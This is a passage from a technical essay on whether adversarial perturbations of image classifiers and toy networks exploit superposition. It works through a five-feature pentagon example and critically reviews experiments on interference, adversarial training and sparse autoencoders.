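*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of this rule for linear classifiers whose inputs are all 0 or 1. It also proves that the problem becomes NP-complete for networks with ReLU layers, again by reduction from vertex cover.

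How far each input can move within its allowed range is easy to overlook. *GeoDA* (2020), an attack that works without access to the network's weights, estimates the decision boundary from queries and treats it as flat. Its sparse version then pushes the inputs with the largest weights in this estimate to the ends of their ranges, and uses binary search to find how few inputs it needs to change. An input with a large weight that is already at the relevant end of its range is still ranked highly but contributes nothing.

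The sparse rule compares only two classes, and Stevinson and colleagues note that another class can interfere with a targeted attack if it lies between the source and the target. The rule also omits the requirement that the correct answer stay the same. For example, if the correct class is defined as the one with the largest input, no other input may rise above the source's, even if the legal range allows it.

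### An illustration with five features

When Elhage and colleagues made all five features in their two-dimensional network equally important and rarely active, the feature directions formed a regular pentagon. The following example uses the same arrangement but is otherwise made up. Features 1 to 5 have directions of length 1 at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees, and each feature's readout direction is the same as its feature direction. Inputs range from 0 to 1, and the correct class is the one with the largest input.

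Input 1 is 1 and the other inputs are 0. The scores of the five classes are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309, so the network correctly chooses class 1. To make it choose class 2, an attacker must close the gap of 0.691 between their scores. The table applies the sparse rule.

| Input | Overlap with feature 2 | Overlap with feature 1 | Effect on score 2 minus score 1 | Room to move in the useful direction | Largest contribution |
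|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.309 | 1 | −0.691 | 1 (down) | 0.691 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.309 | 0.691 | 1 (up) | 0.691 |
| 3 | 0.309 | −0.809 | 1.118 | 1 (up) | 1.118 |
| 4 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0 | none useful | 0 |
| 5 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −1.118 | 0 (already at 0) | 0 |

Changing just one of the two obvious inputs, 1 or 2, cannot make the network predict class 2. Raising input 2 to 1 only produces a tie, and inputs 1 and 2 are then equal. Lowering input 1 shrinks all the scores together, so the network keeps predicting class 1 until every score reaches zero. But raising input 3 works as soon as it passes 0.691 / 1.118, which is 0.618. At 0.7, the score of class 2 is 0.525 and the score of class 1 is 0.434, so the network predicts class 2 even though input 2 is zero and input 1 is still the largest.

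Directions 1 and 3 lie on either side of direction 2, so activating both features moves the activations towards direction 2, which counts as evidence for feature 2. If input 3 rose to 1, the activations would point exactly along direction 2.

The minimal perturbation therefore has an L0 size of 1, but it is not unique. By symmetry, raising input 4 alone past 0.618 makes the network predict 5. An untargeted attack might return either perturbation, and someone who saw only one would draw different conclusions about which features matter depending on which it was.

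On the same input, the best L2 attack targeting class 2 within the legal range lowers input 1 by 0.217 and raises input 2 by 0.217 and input 3 by 0.350, or slightly more to get past the tie. Its L2 size is about 0.465, compared with 0.618 for the sparse attack. It uses both direct evidence and interference, while the sparse attack uses only interference.

This arrangement gives the wrong answer whenever inputs 1 and 3 are both on at similar strengths and the others are off. But if each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the rest, features 1 and 3 are active together in only one input out of 400. Mistakes on such inputs add little to the training loss, so a network can still learn the arrangement.

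With five hidden dimensions, the network could put all five directions at right angles to each other. Each score would then equal its own input, and the network would pick the largest input, which is the correct answer by definition. Any change that altered the network's answer would also alter the correct answer, so no adversarial perturbation of any size would exist. Stevinson and colleagues tested this prediction and the formula for the L2 attack on small trained networks.

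### What the selected inputs leave open

Here the selected input does point to interference, but it doesn't fully reveal the overlaps behind it, because the attack depends on the difference between two overlaps. Input 3 has an effect of 1.118, of which 0.309 comes from its overlap with feature 2 and 0.809 from its negative overlap with feature 1. It fools the network mostly by suppressing the right answer. Interpreting the attack as a sign that features 2 and 3 are represented alike would explain only the smaller part of the effect.

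A minimal perturbation can also fail to reveal a strong overlap. Feature 4 overlaps heavily and equally with features 1 and 2, so changing input 4 doesn't change the gap between them. Stevinson and colleagues give a similar example with three classes in two dimensions, where the directions for classes 1 and 2 are at right angles. If the third direction lies halfway between them, an attack from class 1 to class 2 doesn't change the third input. If it lies 45 degrees from direction 1, on the side away from direction 2, the same attack changes the third input more than either of the others.

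More attacks would not fully solve this. Adding the same vector to every readout direction shifts all the scores equally, so the network's answers stay the same even though the individual overlaps change. Even attacks from every class to every other would therefore determine only the differences between readout directions.

The selected inputs also cannot show which neurons (the layer's individual activations) two features share. Rotating all the input and readout directions by the same angle leaves every dot product between them unchanged, and therefore every $g_i$, as Stevinson and colleagues prove for the best L2 attack. The sparse rule uses only $g$ and the legal ranges, so the minimal perturbation stays the same too. In the pentagon described above, feature 1 uses the first neuron and not the second. After a 45-degree rotation it uses both equally, but raising input 3 past 0.618 still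 changes the network's answer to 2.

Rotating the hidden layer preserves the angles between features, but other changes can alter them. Elhage and colleagues point out that applying any invertible linear map to such a representation and undoing it in the next set of weights gives an identical model. In the pentagon, doubling the second coordinate of every input direction and halving that of every readout direction leaves all the scores unchanged but increases the angle between the input directions of features 1 and 2 from 72 to about 81 degrees.

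It is even possible to get the same attacks with no shared input directions at all. A network with five hidden dimensions could keep the five features at right angles and do the mixing in its readout, so that the score of class 2 is

$$0.309\,x_1 + x_2 + 0.309\,x_3 - 0.809\,x_4 - 0.809\,x_5 .$$

With the other scores mixed in the same way, this network would match the pentagon on every input and so have exactly the same minimal perturbations. Training on this task would probably not produce such a network, because it has the capacity to do better. But the example shows that minimal perturbations depend only on the function from inputs to scores. To infer shared directions from them, one must also know that the network reads each feature along the same direction in which it writes it. Stevinson and colleagues found that this was approximately true in their small networks.

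These arguments about remapping apply to linear hidden layers. Rotating a layer that applies a ReLU to each neuron separately generally changes the network's behaviour, so asking what a particular neuron represents makes more sense there. A list of selected inputs still does not answer that question, because it does not include any neurons.

Researchers disagree about how much features share neurons. The classic example of a shared neuron, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now argues, as a working hypothesis, that superposition was the wrong explanation for that network's confusing neurons, and attributes them instead to problems in its architecture and weak interpretability tools. For language models, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part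 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. If results like these hold widely, the pentagon may be a poor guide to what happens inside trained networks. Even so, overlap is unavoidable at the last layer of a classifier like ResNet-18.

### Interference in wide layers

The pentagon has very large overlaps because it fits five features into two dimensions. Wider layers leave more room. In $m$ dimensions, two random unit vectors typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{m}$. If we take the first vector as an axis, the overlap is the second vector's coordinate along that axis. The squares of the second vector's $m$ coordinates add up to 1, so each square is $1/m$ on average. In the 512 dimensions of ResNet-18's last hidden layer, a typical overlap is about 0.044.

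A network cannot make its features overlap much less by arranging them carefully. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses a known lower bound on the largest overlap among many directions in $m$ dimensions, which approaches the same $1/\sqrt{m}$ when there are far more directions than dimensions. The paper also reports that the average squared overlap roughly follows $1/m$ in the output weights of four families of language models.

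At a typical overlap of 0.044, about 23 fully active features must add up to imitate one. An attacker can pick the most useful overlaps, but a rough calculation suggests that a sparse attack would still not look like the one on the pentagon. Suppose 1,000 features have random directions in 512 dimensions, the readout directions match, and only the source's input is on, at 1. Lowering the source's input or raising the target's has an effect of about 1 per unit. Changing any other input has a typical effect of 0.06 per unit, because it depends on the difference between two overlaps. The largest effect among the other 998 inputs would be around 0.2.

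The sparse rule would therefore select the source's and the target's own inputs first. In the pentagon the order was reversed, with 1.118 for the unrelated input 3 and 0.691 for inputs 1 and 2. In a wide layer, the selected inputs would mostly show direct evidence for the two classes, and interference would provide at most the last bit of change needed to switch the classification.

An L2 attack can make much better use of small overlaps. In the same made-up network, changing only the source's and target's inputs would take an L2 size of 0.71 and would make the two inputs equal, so the source would no longer be the correct answer. If the attack also raises the roughly 500 other inputs that help, the size falls to about 0.50. The source's input then falls to about 0.75, the target's rises to 0.25, and most of the others rise by less than 0.02. With 10,000 features in the same 512 dimensions,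 an L2 size of about 0.22 would be enough.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* points out that networks can also learn negative biases, which suppress small false signals. This puts sparse attacks at a further disadvantage. If a bias removed every signal below 0.2, it would eliminate the combined false signal of 0.18 that four fully active features with typical overlaps would produce.

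Trained directions are not random, though, and a sparse attack depends more on the largest overlaps than on the average. Stevinson and colleagues measured the overlaps between class directions in classifiers trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The average overlap size was 0.16 with 20 dimensions and 0.06 with 100. They also found that classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, tend to lie closer together. A few strong overlaps of this kind could allow a sparse attack that the estimate for random directions would miss.

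The number of features also does not translate directly into a number of pixels. In an image classifier, changing one pixel from black to white may slightly activate many features. To a first approximation, the pixel still has a direction $v_i$, but that direction is the sum of its contributions to all those features, and its effect $g_i$ combines direct evidence with interference. One pixel could in principle exploit dozens of small overlaps between features, and knowing that the pixel was selected would not show which ones.

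## Do attacks follow shared directions in small networks with known features?

The pentagon shows that an attack can work entirely through interference. Whether attacks on trained networks do so must be tested by experiment, which is easiest in small networks whose features the researchers supply. Nearly all experiments so far use dense attacks with a limit on L2 size.

### The original experiment

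The hypothesis goes back to a short section of the 2022 study by Elhage and colleagues. Their network receives a list of feature values between 0 and 1, most of them 0. It compresses the list into fewer dimensions and then tries to reproduce it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction $w_i$ of feature $i$. The network reads and writes each feature along the same direction, which removes one of the ambiguities discussed above. The ReLU turns negative outputs into 0, and $b$ is the bias. There are no classes here, so an attack instead makes the reproduced list less accurate.

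Elhage and colleagues limited each attack's L2 norm to a tenth of the average input's norm. They first tried to find attacks with gradients, but this worked badly on very sparse inputs, where the ReLUs output 0 about 99% of the time and pass no gradient back. So they calculated the attacks from the weights instead. For each feature $i$, they changed every input $j$ in proportion to the overlap $w_i \cdot w_j$, then kept the most harmful of these attacks. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

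Part of this agreement is simple arithmetic. Before the ReLU, an attack of length $\lambda$ in these proportions moves the readout of feature $i$ by

$$\lambda \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}.$$

If all directions have length 1, the sum under the root equals Elhage and colleagues' count of the features that share a dimension with feature $i$. It is 1 for a feature at right angles to all the others, 2 for a pair of opposite directions and 2.5 for the pentagon. The squared shift must therefore grow in proportion to the number of features per dimension. The experiment also shows that the ReLU and the bias didn't filter out this effect, as they might have. But because the researchers built the attacks from the overlaps, the experiment doesn't show whether an attacker who searched freely would use them.

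### Changing superposition and changing robustness

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* extends the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on data of varying sparsity, ranging from every feature being active in every input to each being active a tenth of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition. The main attack adds a little random noise to get away from points with no gradient, then takes one gradient step of limited L2 size.

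Vulnerability rose with superposition under this attack too. The two had a correlation of about 0.99 when attacks were calculated in the older way. Gorton and Lewis also drew the overlapping features that an input activates. In an ordinary network, a clean input activated few of them and an attacked input activated many at once, as expected if the attack worked through interference.

Making features rarer changes the data as well as the network, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the network. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in data should make attacks less effective, not more, because fewer active features leave fewer active ReLUs for an attack to work through. They also compared networks trained on the same data with and without adversarial training, in which half of the training loss came from attacked inputs. The adversarially trained networks were less vulnerable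 and represented fewer features per dimension. In the pair they examined closely, the average overlap was about half as large in the adversarially trained network.

In a similar earlier experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained against the attacks they had calculated. This reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attack vectors 80% as long as the input vector.

In the newer paper, vulnerability doesn't always increase with superposition. It drops sharply at the point where the features settle into opposite pairs, two to a dimension, and then climbs again. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the drop. A plausible reason is that opposite features can only cause negative false signals in each other. If one is on and the other is off, the ReLU erases the false signal. Neither feature overlaps with anything outside the pair, so an attack can still disturb the active feature but can't make use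 of dozens of others. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation. Whatever the cause, the drop means that vulnerability depends on how the features are arranged as well as how many there are per dimension.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* repeats the experiment and adds up each feature's overlaps with all the others. The features that survive adversarial training have totals near −1. The paper interprets this as a sign of opposite pairs, but any set of unit vectors that sums to zero gives the same total. In the pentagon, for example, each feature has two overlaps of 0.309 and two of −0.809, which add up to −1.

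A more informative experiment in the same paper used 30 strong features, with values up to 6, and 70 weak ones, with values of at most 0.2. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels, while ordinary training dropped none at the two sparsest levels. The paper concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by removing features that attacks can easily disrupt.

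I think this weakens the case for interference more than it strengthens it.

 

The attack's size was a tenth of the average input length, or roughly 1, which is about five times the largest value of a weak feature. An attack this large can completely erase or fake a weak feature, so a network gains little from representing it, even at right angles to every other feature. Adversarial training could therefore reduce superposition even if interference didn't cause the original vulnerability.

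The effect of adversarial training on superposition may also depend on the task. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) estimates the number of features from how evenly a sparse autoencoder's entries share the total activation. In toy networks, this estimate correlated at 0.94 with the observable amount of superposition. In larger networks, adversarial training sometimes raised the estimate while improving robustness, mainly when the task was simple and the network had spare capacity. This counts against a general rule that robustness requires less superposition, though not conclusively, because the estimate depends on the autoencoder.

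### Attacks on a task with a known answer

A network trained to reproduce a list is an odd target for attack, because even a perfect one would copy the perturbation into its output. Stevinson and colleagues avoided this problem by using the classification task described earlier, in which the correct class is the one with the largest sum of inputs. An attack on their linear network succeeds only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct one.

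The attack, projected gradient descent, takes 50 gradient steps and shrinks the perturbation back to the permitted L2 size whenever it grows too large. Stevinson and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the successful perturbations with the best L2 attack calculated from the weights. Cosine similarity is 1 if two perturbations change all inputs in the same proportions and 0 if they are unrelated. The average similarities were between 0.92 and 0.97, while random directions scored 0.

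An independent replication in 2026 reached 1.00 in all three network sizes, probably because it let the attack keep improving after the network's answer first changed. It also added a control that the original lacked, using only random directions that fooled the network.

| Classes and dimensions | Attacks in the original study | Attacks in the replication | All random directions | Random directions that succeed |
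|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 classes in 2 dimensions | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| 30 classes in 10 dimensions | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| 90 classes in 30 dimensions | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

Why do successful random directions resemble the best attack at all? In a linear network, a perturbation of length $\lambda$ raises the target's score relative to the source's by $\lambda \|g\| \cos\theta$, where $g$ is the list of input effects from the previous section and $\theta$ is the angle between the perturbation and $g$. To succeed, it has to overcome the source's lead $L$, so

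$$\cos\theta > \frac{L}{\lambda\,\|g\|}.$$

If the lead is 40% of the most that an attack of this length could achieve, every successful perturbation has a similarity above 0.4, however the attacker found it. The similarity of successful attacks therefore shouldn't be compared with zero. In the smallest network, success alone accounts for a similarity of 0.64, which makes the original result of 0.97 much less striking. In the largest, it accounts for only 0.21, so the original result of 0.92 is still far above the baseline.

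The high similarity between the attacks and the formula mostly confirms that the attack is good at solving the problem it was given. In a linear network, $g$ is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, so an attack that follows gradients should find it whether or not the features overlap. In the replication, targeted attacks still matched the formula when every class had its own dimension, although they failed to fool the network. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that the formula alone does not establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

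It is still evidence about interference, because much of $g$ lies on inputs that belong to neither the source nor the target. All three networks have three classes per dimension. Suppose their class directions have length 1 and are spread evenly, and the source and target directions are at right angles. The squared entries of $g$ then add up to 6, with 1 each from the source's and target's own inputs and 4 from the inputs for unrelated classes. A perturbation that changed only the source's and target's inputs could reach a similarity of at most $\sqrt{2/6}$, about 0.58. So attacks with similarities above 0.9 must also be changing the unrelated inputs, in roughly the proportions that the overlaps predict.

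The match also held when Stevinson and colleagues applied a ReLU to the class scores, with similarities of 0.96 and 0.92 in the two larger networks. It was weaker for attacks that do not use exact gradients. In the 90-class network, an attack that estimates gradients from trial changes reached 0.79, and Square Attack, a random search, reached 0.55. Those tests used half the perturbation size, and nobody has reported the matching control with successful random directions, so it is hard to say how much of the 0.55 comes simply from the attack succeeding.

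### Changing the overlaps

Experiments that change the overlaps directly are more convincing. In one experiment, Stevinson and colleagues kept one class direction at right angles to all the others during training. Attacks between the other classes then did not perturb that class's inputs, as the formula predicts.

They also removed the bottleneck by giving the network as many dimensions as classes. The network learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any size they tried. Robust accuracy (the share of inputs still classified correctly under attack) fell steadily as the bottleneck narrowed.

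| Classes per dimension | 2 dimensions, original | 2 dimensions, replication | 5 dimensions, original | 5 dimensions, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

The top row seems slightly inconsistent with the claim that no attack succeeded, possibly because robust accuracy also counts inputs that the network got wrong before the attack and inputs whose correct class the perturbation changed. The replication shows the same trend as the original. The other differences may arise because the replicators trained their networks for longer and used a stronger search than the one in the original's released code.

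Going down a column adds classes as well as overlap, and more classes give an attack more possible wrong answers. Similarly, Shi and colleagues point out that the test without a bottleneck changes the width relative to the number of classes, and does not compare overlapping and non-overlapping features in a network of the same shape. That comparison is impossible when there are more features than dimensions. The replication partly avoids this problem by comparing pairs of classes within the same network. Attacks succeeded more often between classes whose directions interfered more strongly.

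Stevinson and colleagues then asked whether perturbations made for one network fool another. They trained networks from different random starting points on three kinds of data. In the first, inputs were active independently; in the second, they came in pairs that tended to be active together; in the third, the classes formed a ring and neighbours were often active together. The more structure the data had, the more alike the networks' overlaps became. With six classes in two dimensions, the correlation between two networks' overlaps averaged 0.18 for independent inputs, 0.47 for pairs and 0.92 for the ring. The share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 33% and then 98%.

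This is probably the best evidence that a perturbation carries information about a particular arrangement of features. Direct evidence for a class should work similarly in every network that has learned the task, so it can't easily explain why 95% of attacks failed to transfer between networks trained on independent inputs. However, the three conditions differ in the kind of data the attacked inputs came from as well as in geometry, and some kinds may leave more inputs close to a decision boundary. The replication found the same trend with different magnitudes.

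It also found that when space was short and two features were nearly always active together, the network gave them almost the same direction. With enough room, the network kept them close to right angles. Elhage and colleagues had seen correlated features merge in a similar way. A large overlap can therefore mean that two features occur together in the data, and an attack that exploits it would not show that the network had packed two unrelated concepts into the same space.

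### Combining two features on MNIST

The closest work to an attack on a few features is *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, by Wilkinson and Anley of the security company NCC Group. They trained a network on MNIST's handwritten digits and split it into two branches. Both start from the same layer of 128 features, which the network computes directly from the pixels. The standard branch passes these features directly to the final layer. The other branch compresses them into two dimensions and expands them again before using the same final layer. The bottleneck reduces accuracy on ordinary digits only slightly, from 95.8% to 94.3%.

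Nearly 40 of the 128 features became active, and these all had to fit into two dimensions. When Wilkinson and Anley plotted the directions of these features, the ones for 5 lay between those for 0 and those for 3, as in the pentagon, where activating features 1 and 3 together imitates feature 2. So they added the pixel pattern that most strongly activates one of the 0 features to the pattern that most strongly activates one of the 3 features.

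The branch with the bottleneck confidently classified the result as a 5. Before the unpacking, the two strongest features were those for 0 and 3, but after it, four features for 5 were active. The standard branch gave no class a high score, though its highest was for 3. Wilkinson and Anley then drew a combined 3 and 0 by hand, using only black and white pixels. The bottleneck branch again classified the image as a 5, and the standard branch again scored 3 highest.

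The two branches receive the same features and share a final layer, so the bottleneck must be responsible for their different answers. The researchers also predicted the wrong answer from the geometry before making the image, without any search. But these are two hand-picked examples with no success rate, in a bottleneck far narrower than most networks have. A 3 drawn over a 0 also has no obvious correct answer, so the images are not adversarial perturbations in the strict sense. The attack combines only two features but changes many pixels, so its L0 size is small only if one counts features.

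Two features could imitate a third in a larger network only if their overlaps with it were large. Wilkinson and Anley measured overlaps in toy networks with up to about 1,000 dimensions. For each feature, they recorded how far its angle with the most overlapping other feature fell short of 90 degrees. The average shortfall dropped to about 8 degrees as the networks grew, then rose to about 12 degrees somewhere between 256 and 512 dimensions. They could not explain the rise. These angles correspond to overlaps of 0.14 and 0.21, which are not far from chance, since a few thousand random directions in 512 dimensions would give a worst-case shortfall of about 9 degrees.

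Wilkinson and Anley found much larger overlaps in Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 language models. In a dictionary of about 65,000 features, a feature's strongest overlap with another feature averaged 0.49, and its 27th strongest averaged 0.25. They conclude that any four of a feature's 27 strongest neighbours could together imitate it. However, they did not separate unrelated features from related ones, such as two features for similar topics, which are likely to have similar directions. Shi and colleagues also point out that the Gemma Scope release includes a warning that many dictionary entries probably overlap. The figures may reflect how the autoencoder divides up concepts as much as interference in the language model.

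### What would a sparse attack select?

No published experiment appears to have run an L0 attack on a network with known features, so conclusions about the sparse case come from derivation. Such an experiment would be easy, since a network with 90 inputs has only 4,005 pairs of inputs to check.

The calculation for the networks of Stevinson and colleagues can be extended to individual inputs, assuming one input per class. The source and target inputs each have an effect of 1, and the squared effects of the unrelated inputs add up to 4. With 6 classes, there are four unrelated inputs, so each has a typical effect of about 1, as large as that of the source or target input. The typical effect falls to 0.38 with 30 classes and 0.21 with 90. Dense attacks match the formula closely in all three networks, but unrelated inputs would be far more useful to a sparse attack in the smallest network than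 in the largest.

The attack must leave the correct answer unchanged. Suppose that only the source's input is on at first. The attack can then raise the target's input only to just below the source's. If no other input changes, the source's score stays ahead, so every successful perturbation has to include at least one unrelated input. In this task, then, even a sparse attack in a wide layer would have to use interference.

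In the 90-class network, changing two inputs would usually be enough to switch the prediction from the source class to the target. Raising the target's input almost to the level of the source's closes nearly the whole gap, and a slight push from an unrelated input closes the remainder. About half of the 88 unrelated inputs push in the right direction, so about 44 pairs would work equally well. We could therefore infer the sign of an unrelated input's effect from the attack's choice of it, but not whether its overlap was unusually strong.

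## Do attacks follow shared directions in trained image classifiers?

Stevinson and colleagues also attacked trained image classifiers, again working at the last layer, where each class has a known direction. Most of their networks were vision transformers, which cut an image into small squares and process them together. They trained these on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They inserted a linear bottleneck just before the class scores, and its width controlled how much the class directions had to overlap. The attacks were dense, and in the main experiments they could change every colour value by at most 2 on the 0 to 255 scale.

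### Two profiles of one attack

Suppose an attack makes a network label a truck as a car. Stevinson and colleagues describe its effect on the other classes in two ways. The input-space profile estimates how far the pixel change pushes the score of each class $c$:

$$a_c = g_c \cdot \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation and $g_c$ is the gradient of that class's score at the original image. The latent profile needs no image at all, only the weights of the last layer:

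$$r_c = w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s).$$

It gives the overlap between the direction of class $c$ and the direction of the attack from source class $s$ to target class $t$.

They then calculated the correlation between the two profiles across classes. They left out the source and target classes because every attack lowers the source's score and raises the target's, which would inflate the correlation. In their example, the attack on the truck also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps. The table gives the average correlations for successful attacks on the transformers.

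| Dataset | 0.2 dimensions per class | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Two other kinds of network showed the same trend. On CIFAR-10, the correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.33 in ResNet-50 and from 0.70 to 0.15 in MLP-Mixer. With the narrowest bottleneck, of two dimensions, ResNet-50 still classified 94.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, so poor accuracy doesn't explain its result. That was a concern with the transformer, which classified only 59% correctly with the same bottleneck.

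What does the correlation measure? The gradient $g_c$ passes through the bottleneck, so we can write it as $J^\top w_c$, where $J$ contains the slopes of the bottleneck activations with respect to the pixels. The input-space profile then becomes

$$a_c = w_c \cdot (J\delta).$$

$J\delta$ is approximately the shift the attack causes in the bottleneck. Each profile therefore measures a shift along every class direction, and the two profiles match if the attack moves the activations roughly in the direction $w_t - w_s$.

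This is good evidence about the direction of the attack, but weaker evidence that the attack works through interference. Moving towards "car" also raises the score for "ship" because the two directions overlap in the network, but the higher "ship" score doesn't help an attacker who wants the answer "car". Pasting a real car over the truck would raise the "ship" score too. In the toy networks, by contrast, the attack succeeded partly by using the inputs for unrelated classes.

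As in the toy networks, an attack must produce some agreement just to succeed. In a two-dimensional bottleneck, the activations can move only within a plane, and the attack has to move them at least partly in the right direction. If ten class directions are evenly spaced around that plane, and the activations shift in a random direction that favours the target over the source, the correlation averages between 0.58 and 0.69, depending on how far apart the two classes lie. This makes the 0.89 somewhat less impressive. The 0.61 for CIFAR-100 is arguably the stronger result, because the same calculation gives only about 0.18 in 20 dimensions. Real class directions are less evenly spread, which would raise that figure, and Stevinson and colleagues do not report such a control for their image classifiers.

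### What a correlation of 0.16 means

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one profile that the other accounts for. A correlation of 0.89 corresponds to about 79%, and 0.16 to less than 3%. So when a CIFAR-10 transformer has ten dimensions for its ten classes, we can learn almost nothing from overlaps at the last layer about how an attack shifts the other eight scores. Larger attacks, with changes of up to 8 out of 255, raised the correlation to 0.30, which corresponds to only 9%.

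Part of this drop comes from the measure itself. Widening the bottleneck from two to ten dimensions reduced the average size of the overlaps from 0.61 to 0.12. When the class directions are nearly at right angles, every other class's overlap with the attack direction is close to zero, so the latent profile has little variation left to correlate with anything.

Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers have even more dimensions per class, often hundreds of dimensions for ten classes. The ImageNet version of ResNet-18 has about half as many dimensions as classes, so it is closer to the column for 0.5 dimensions per class, where the correlations were between 0.40 and 0.59. But the 0.59 came from a bottleneck of five dimensions and the 0.40 from one of 100, and Stevinson and colleagues did not test a classifier with 1,000 classes.

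Their measurements of accuracy under attack seem to me to matter more than the correlations.

 In the toy networks, removing the overlaps removed the attacks. In the CIFAR-10 transformers, widening the bottleneck from two dimensions to ten raised accuracy on ordinary images from 57.6% to 89.1%, but accuracy under attack only crept up from 11.5% to 13.8%. Of the images that the network classified correctly before the attack, about 20% survived with the narrow bottleneck and 15% with the wide one. Stevinson and colleagues point out that accuracy on blurred and noisy images did rise along with ordinary accuracy, and conclude that adversarial vulnerability is not just a symptom of limited capacity. That seems right, but the same numbers imply that a network does not need much overlap at its last layer to be vulnerable. (A weaker attack might have shown a larger difference, since this one left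 little accuracy to compare.)

Weight decay, a common training penalty that keeps weights small, can also lead a network to use few dimensions, even without a bottleneck. Stevinson and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 transformers with 384 dimensions before the class scores. They measured the effective dimension as the number of principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most) needed to cover 95% of the variance. As they raised the weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0, the effective dimension fell from 29 to 6 and the correlation between the profiles rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

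They take this as a sign that standard regularisation may create vulnerabilities. But they report only the correlation, not whether attacks succeeded more often. The lowest correlation, 0.14, also occurred at a weight decay of 0.1, the value in their standard training recipe. The number of dimensions alone does not determine the correlation, because an effective dimension of 10 gave 0.40 here, while an actual bottleneck of 10 dimensions gave 0.16.

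The overlaps seem to depend on which classes a network confuses. Transformers trained only on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points arranged their class directions similarly. Stevinson and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a transformer that had been pretrained on millions of other images and classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly. Its class directions were about equally spaced, in an order that changed from run to run. Consistent overlaps between class directions may therefore occur because the classes look alike, which is different from two unrelated concepts sharing a direction.

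The profile comparison would also work for sparse attacks, though the measured change in each class score would be better than $a_c$, because gradients poorly predict the effect of large pixel changes.

### Can sparse autoencoders detect interference in earlier layers?

Even if the last layer explains little in a wide network, interference could still occur in earlier layers, where researchers have looked for it with sparse autoencoders.

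Stevinson and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to study this question in CLIP, a large vision transformer trained on images and captions. They collected 10,000 images that CLIP classified correctly, along with attacked copies that it misclassified, and used autoencoders that turn 768 activations into 49,152 dictionary entries. To check that the autoencoders did not filter the attacks out, they replaced a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. CLIP still classified 99% of the clean images correctly at three of the four layers they report, and 86% at the deepest. On the attacked images, accuracy rose from zero to 1 or 2% at the same three layers and to 11% at the deepest, so the dictionaries preserve most of what makes the attacks work. The paper's plots compare how many entries clean, attacked and noisy images activate, and how many of those entries they share. The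 plots do not show whether the entries an attack newly activates overlap with the features it needs to change.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* reports that, after the last stage of ResNet-18, a clean ImageNet picture activated 126 dictionary entries on average, and a picture altered by projected gradient descent activated 351. Attacks that work through interference should activate many features at once, but an autoencoder trained on ordinary images may also need many entries to approximate any unusual activations, whatever their cause. An attack with a single gradient step raised the count only to 128, so dense attacks do not always produce such a large increase.

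The main experiment in that paper uses ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had trained against dense L2 attacks of different sizes. Gorton and Lewis trained autoencoders on each network's activations, allowing 8, 16 or 32 active entries at a time. Reconstruction error was smaller for more robust networks. They argue that superposition makes activations harder to reconstruct because it means more features in total, more of them active on each image, and more confusion between neighbouring directions. They cannot think of any change to the network besides less superposition that would lower the error.

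Adversarial training could lower a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error without reducing superposition, because the error depends on how many features are active as well as on how much their directions overlap. Adversarial training plausibly reduces the number of active features, since it teaches a network to ignore faint patterns. For example, suppose a layer with 512 activations represents 400 features, all at right angles, with 40 active on a typical image. An autoencoder limited to 32 active entries must leave some out. If adversarial training makes the network discard half of its features, so that 200 remain and 20 are active at a time, the same autoencoder can reconstruct everything and the error falls to zero, even though neither network had any superposition.

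The feature count of Bereska and colleagues does not rely on reconstruction error. They add up how strongly each dictionary entry activates over many images and convert the totals into shares $p_i$. The effective number of features is

$$F = e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

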